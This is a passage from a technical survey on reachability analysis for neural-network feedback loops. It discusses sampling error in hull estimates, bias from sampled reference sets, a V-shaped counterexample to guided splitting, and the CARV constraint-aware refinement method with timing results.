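The result assumes that the edge of the reachable set comes from the surface of the initial set, so it doesn't cover cases like the absolute-value network. For a two-variable loop with L = 1, the paper calculates that 1,400 random starts on the surface give an accuracy of 0.02 with a probability of at least 99.99%. For a six-dimensional box 0.5 wide along every axis, the same formula requires more than 20 billion starts.

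The shape of the initial set also affects the rate. Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, showed that sampling the surface works much better when that surface is smooth. If every surface point is within δ of a sample, the simplest argument limits the error to Lδ. They proved a limit of

½(L/r + H)δ²

where r is the radius of a ball that can roll along the surface on both sides, and H limits how fast the loop's derivative changes. For a disc of radius 1 that the system leaves unchanged, samples with δ = 0.1 give a limit of 0.005 instead of 0.1.

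This theorem doesn't cover the usual problems in this field. A box has corners, so no ball can roll around it from the inside, and a ReLU network has kinks where its derivative jumps. The limit could apply to a tanh controller with a rounded initial set if, as the theorem also requires, small changes in the starting state can move the output in every direction. Even then, the number of samples needed to cover the surface of a six-dimensional set grows with the fifth power of 1/δ.

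The most recent results suggest that this dependence on dimension is unavoidable for random samples. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, studied how many random samples are needed to recover the reachable set itself, including any holes, to within a distance r. They proved that the number grows roughly as

(e^(LT)/r)ⁿ

where T is the length of the run and L now limits how fast nearby trajectories can separate. No method of estimating the set from independent random samples can do better in the worst case. In a system that doubles all distances, for example, the same accuracy takes 2ⁿ times as many samples, or 64 times as many with six variables. The sum example has the same dependence on accuracy, since its shortfall falls in proportion to N^(−1/n). Finding the sides of a box can therefore be as hard as finding the whole set.

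This worst-case limit doesn't apply to adversarial sampling, because each new sample depends on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues therefore tested it on simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the number of samples. The slopes imply that halving the error multiplies the number of samples by these factors:

| State variables | Uniform sampling | Adversarial sampling |
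|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | 65 | 23 |

They conclude that adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. Judging by their slopes, the scaling also seems to improve slightly, because a change in the constants alone would leave the factors in the two columns equal. But adversarial sampling gets less effective as the number of variables rises, so it only delays the problem.

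A small hull error matters less in guided splitting than when the samples are used as the estimate, because the final bound is sound regardless of the error. GSG only needs the shortfalls to be similar on all sides, or smaller than the slack to be removed. Early in a run, the slack is often so large that even a poor hull is good enough. The shortfall starts to matter once the bounds are fairly tight.

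### Sampled reference sets make errors look larger

Researchers usually measure a bound's error against a reference set that also comes from samples. If that set is too small, even a perfect bound has a positive error.

Suppose a system has n outputs, each a different sum or difference of all n state variables. With samples from anywhere in the initial box, an *exact* bounding box would get roughly these reported errors:

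| State variables and outputs | 1,000 reference samples | 1 million reference samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.8 |

A million samples are accurate enough for most purposes with two variables, but with six they make a perfect bound look 80% too large. The samples miss only about 5% of the range at each end of each output, but the volume is the product of all six ranges, so the errors compound.

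This hardly affects the large errors in the literature. If the reference area is 4% too small, a true error of 1,590 is measured as 1,656. Small errors change much more in relative terms. With the same reference, true errors of 0.01 and 0.05 are measured as 0.052 and 0.094, so a fivefold difference shrinks to less than twofold. The lowest errors on random networks were between 0.01 and 0.02, so those reference sets had to be accurate to well under 1%.

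A shared reference can't reverse the order of two methods, because it divides both areas by the same number. Comparisons between papers are less reliable, since one paper may use many more reference samples than another.

The bias also favours methods that estimate the set from samples. In 2021, Lew and colleagues compared such a method with Reach-LP on a small neural feedback loop and found it much faster and more accurate. Their "ground truth" was the convex hull of a million samples from the same method. The loop had only two state variables, so the bias is probably far too small to explain the result, but it could affect a similar comparison with six state variables. Their method is guaranteed to cover the reachable set only with high probability, and only if L is known, while Reach-LP's bounds are always sound.

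One way to limit the bias is to calculate both a reference that is too small and one that is too large. For smooth systems, *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) pads the hull of the sampled trajectories so that it contains the true reachable set. The amount of padding depends on how densely the trajectories cover the possible directions. The true error then lies between the errors measured against the padded and unpadded hulls.

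### A danger region inside the hull

Even an exact hull can stop the splitting too early to prove safety. A box or convex hull fills any gaps in the reachable set, and a danger region can lie in one of those gaps.

Suppose the position p starts between −1 and 1, and the controller sets the height h of the next state to |p| while p stays the same. The reachable set is a V with its lowest point at height 0 and the ends of its arms at height 1. No trajectory enters the danger region, which is between the arms, where p is between −0.1 and 0.1 and h is between 0.7 and 0.9.

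With the two-ReLU network for |p|, CROWN returns the exact range of h, from 0 to 1. If the samples include starts at −1, 0 and 1, the sampled box is also exact. The first bound fits inside it, so SG and GSG stop after one call. That bound covers the danger region, so the result is inconclusive.

Four equal cells would have been enough for a proof:

| Starting position | Bound on h | Why it avoids the danger region |
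|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | p is too low |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | h is too low |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | h is too low |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | p is too high |

A slightly short hull would help here. The first bound and the bounds of both halves would extend beyond the hull, so GSG would make these four cells and prove safety by accident after seven calls. But this doesn't work for every danger region. Suppose the region is just above the right arm instead, with p between 0.5 and 0.55 and h between 0.65 and 0.7. The cell from 0.5 to 0.75 has a bound of 0.5 to 0.75 on both p and h, which covers the whole region. This bound is well inside the hull even if the samples fall a little short, so GSG never splits the cell, although one more split would prove safety.

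The solution is to choose which cells to split based on the property. A cell needs splitting if its bound overlaps the danger region, whether or not the bound extends outside the hull. In the first example, this rule takes seven calls and no simulations. Xiang and colleagues used the same principle in their specification-guided algorithm for isolated networks.

### Refining only the bounds that conflict with a constraint

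Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, applied this principle to the time steps of a feedback loop instead of to cells. Their method, CARV, doesn't split the initial set at all. It works in these steps:

- Bound the next state from the box at the current step, which is fast but loose.
- If this box doesn't conflict with a safety constraint, keep it and continue, however loose it is.
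- If it does, recalculate it with a symbolic analysis, like CLIPPER's, that starts from an earlier step whose bound is already refined. CARV tries the most recent refined step first, because longer calculations take more time and memory.
- If the conflict remains, go back to the initial set and recalculate a chain of symbolic bounds, each covering at most a fixed number of steps.
- If there is still a conflict, report that the proof has failed.

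CARV was tested on a double integrator over 30 steps and on a ground robot that has to avoid two round obstacles over 52 steps. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Method | Double integrator | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform cells | 20.79 | 540.10 |
| Symbolic bounds at every step | 29.42 | Out of memory |
| Symbolic bounds at fixed intervals | 1.77, not proved | 9.71, not proved |
| CARV | 3.11 | 9.32 |

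For the ground robot, the uniform grid needed 6 × 6 × 18 = 648 cells, or 33,696 one-step bounds, and used all 32 GB of memory. CARV was 58 times faster. It needed no symbolic calculations until step 35, when a box first overlapped an obstacle.

CARV also handled harder problems better. When Rober and How increased the radii of both obstacles, the fixed schedule failed after an increase of only 0.002, even at its best setting. The same 648 cells worked up to an increase of 0.11. CARV worked up to 0.20 with symbolic calculations of at most 10 steps, and up to 0.29 with at most 24. No method that uses a single box per step could work beyond 0.33. In a later test on the six-variable quadrotor, Rober found that the fixed schedule took slightly longer than CARV and still failed.

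These tests don't compare CARV with GSG. Rober and How decided against guided splitting because it can take many iterations to converge, and they found the uniform grid by trial and error. A better-shaped grid, or guided cells, might have narrowed the gap.

CARV would also fail on the V-shaped example. It keeps one box per time step, and the smallest possible box around the V contains the danger region, so tightening cannot produce a proof without splitting. A verifier could combine the two methods by first tightening a conflicting bound symbolically, then splitting the cell only if the conflict remains.
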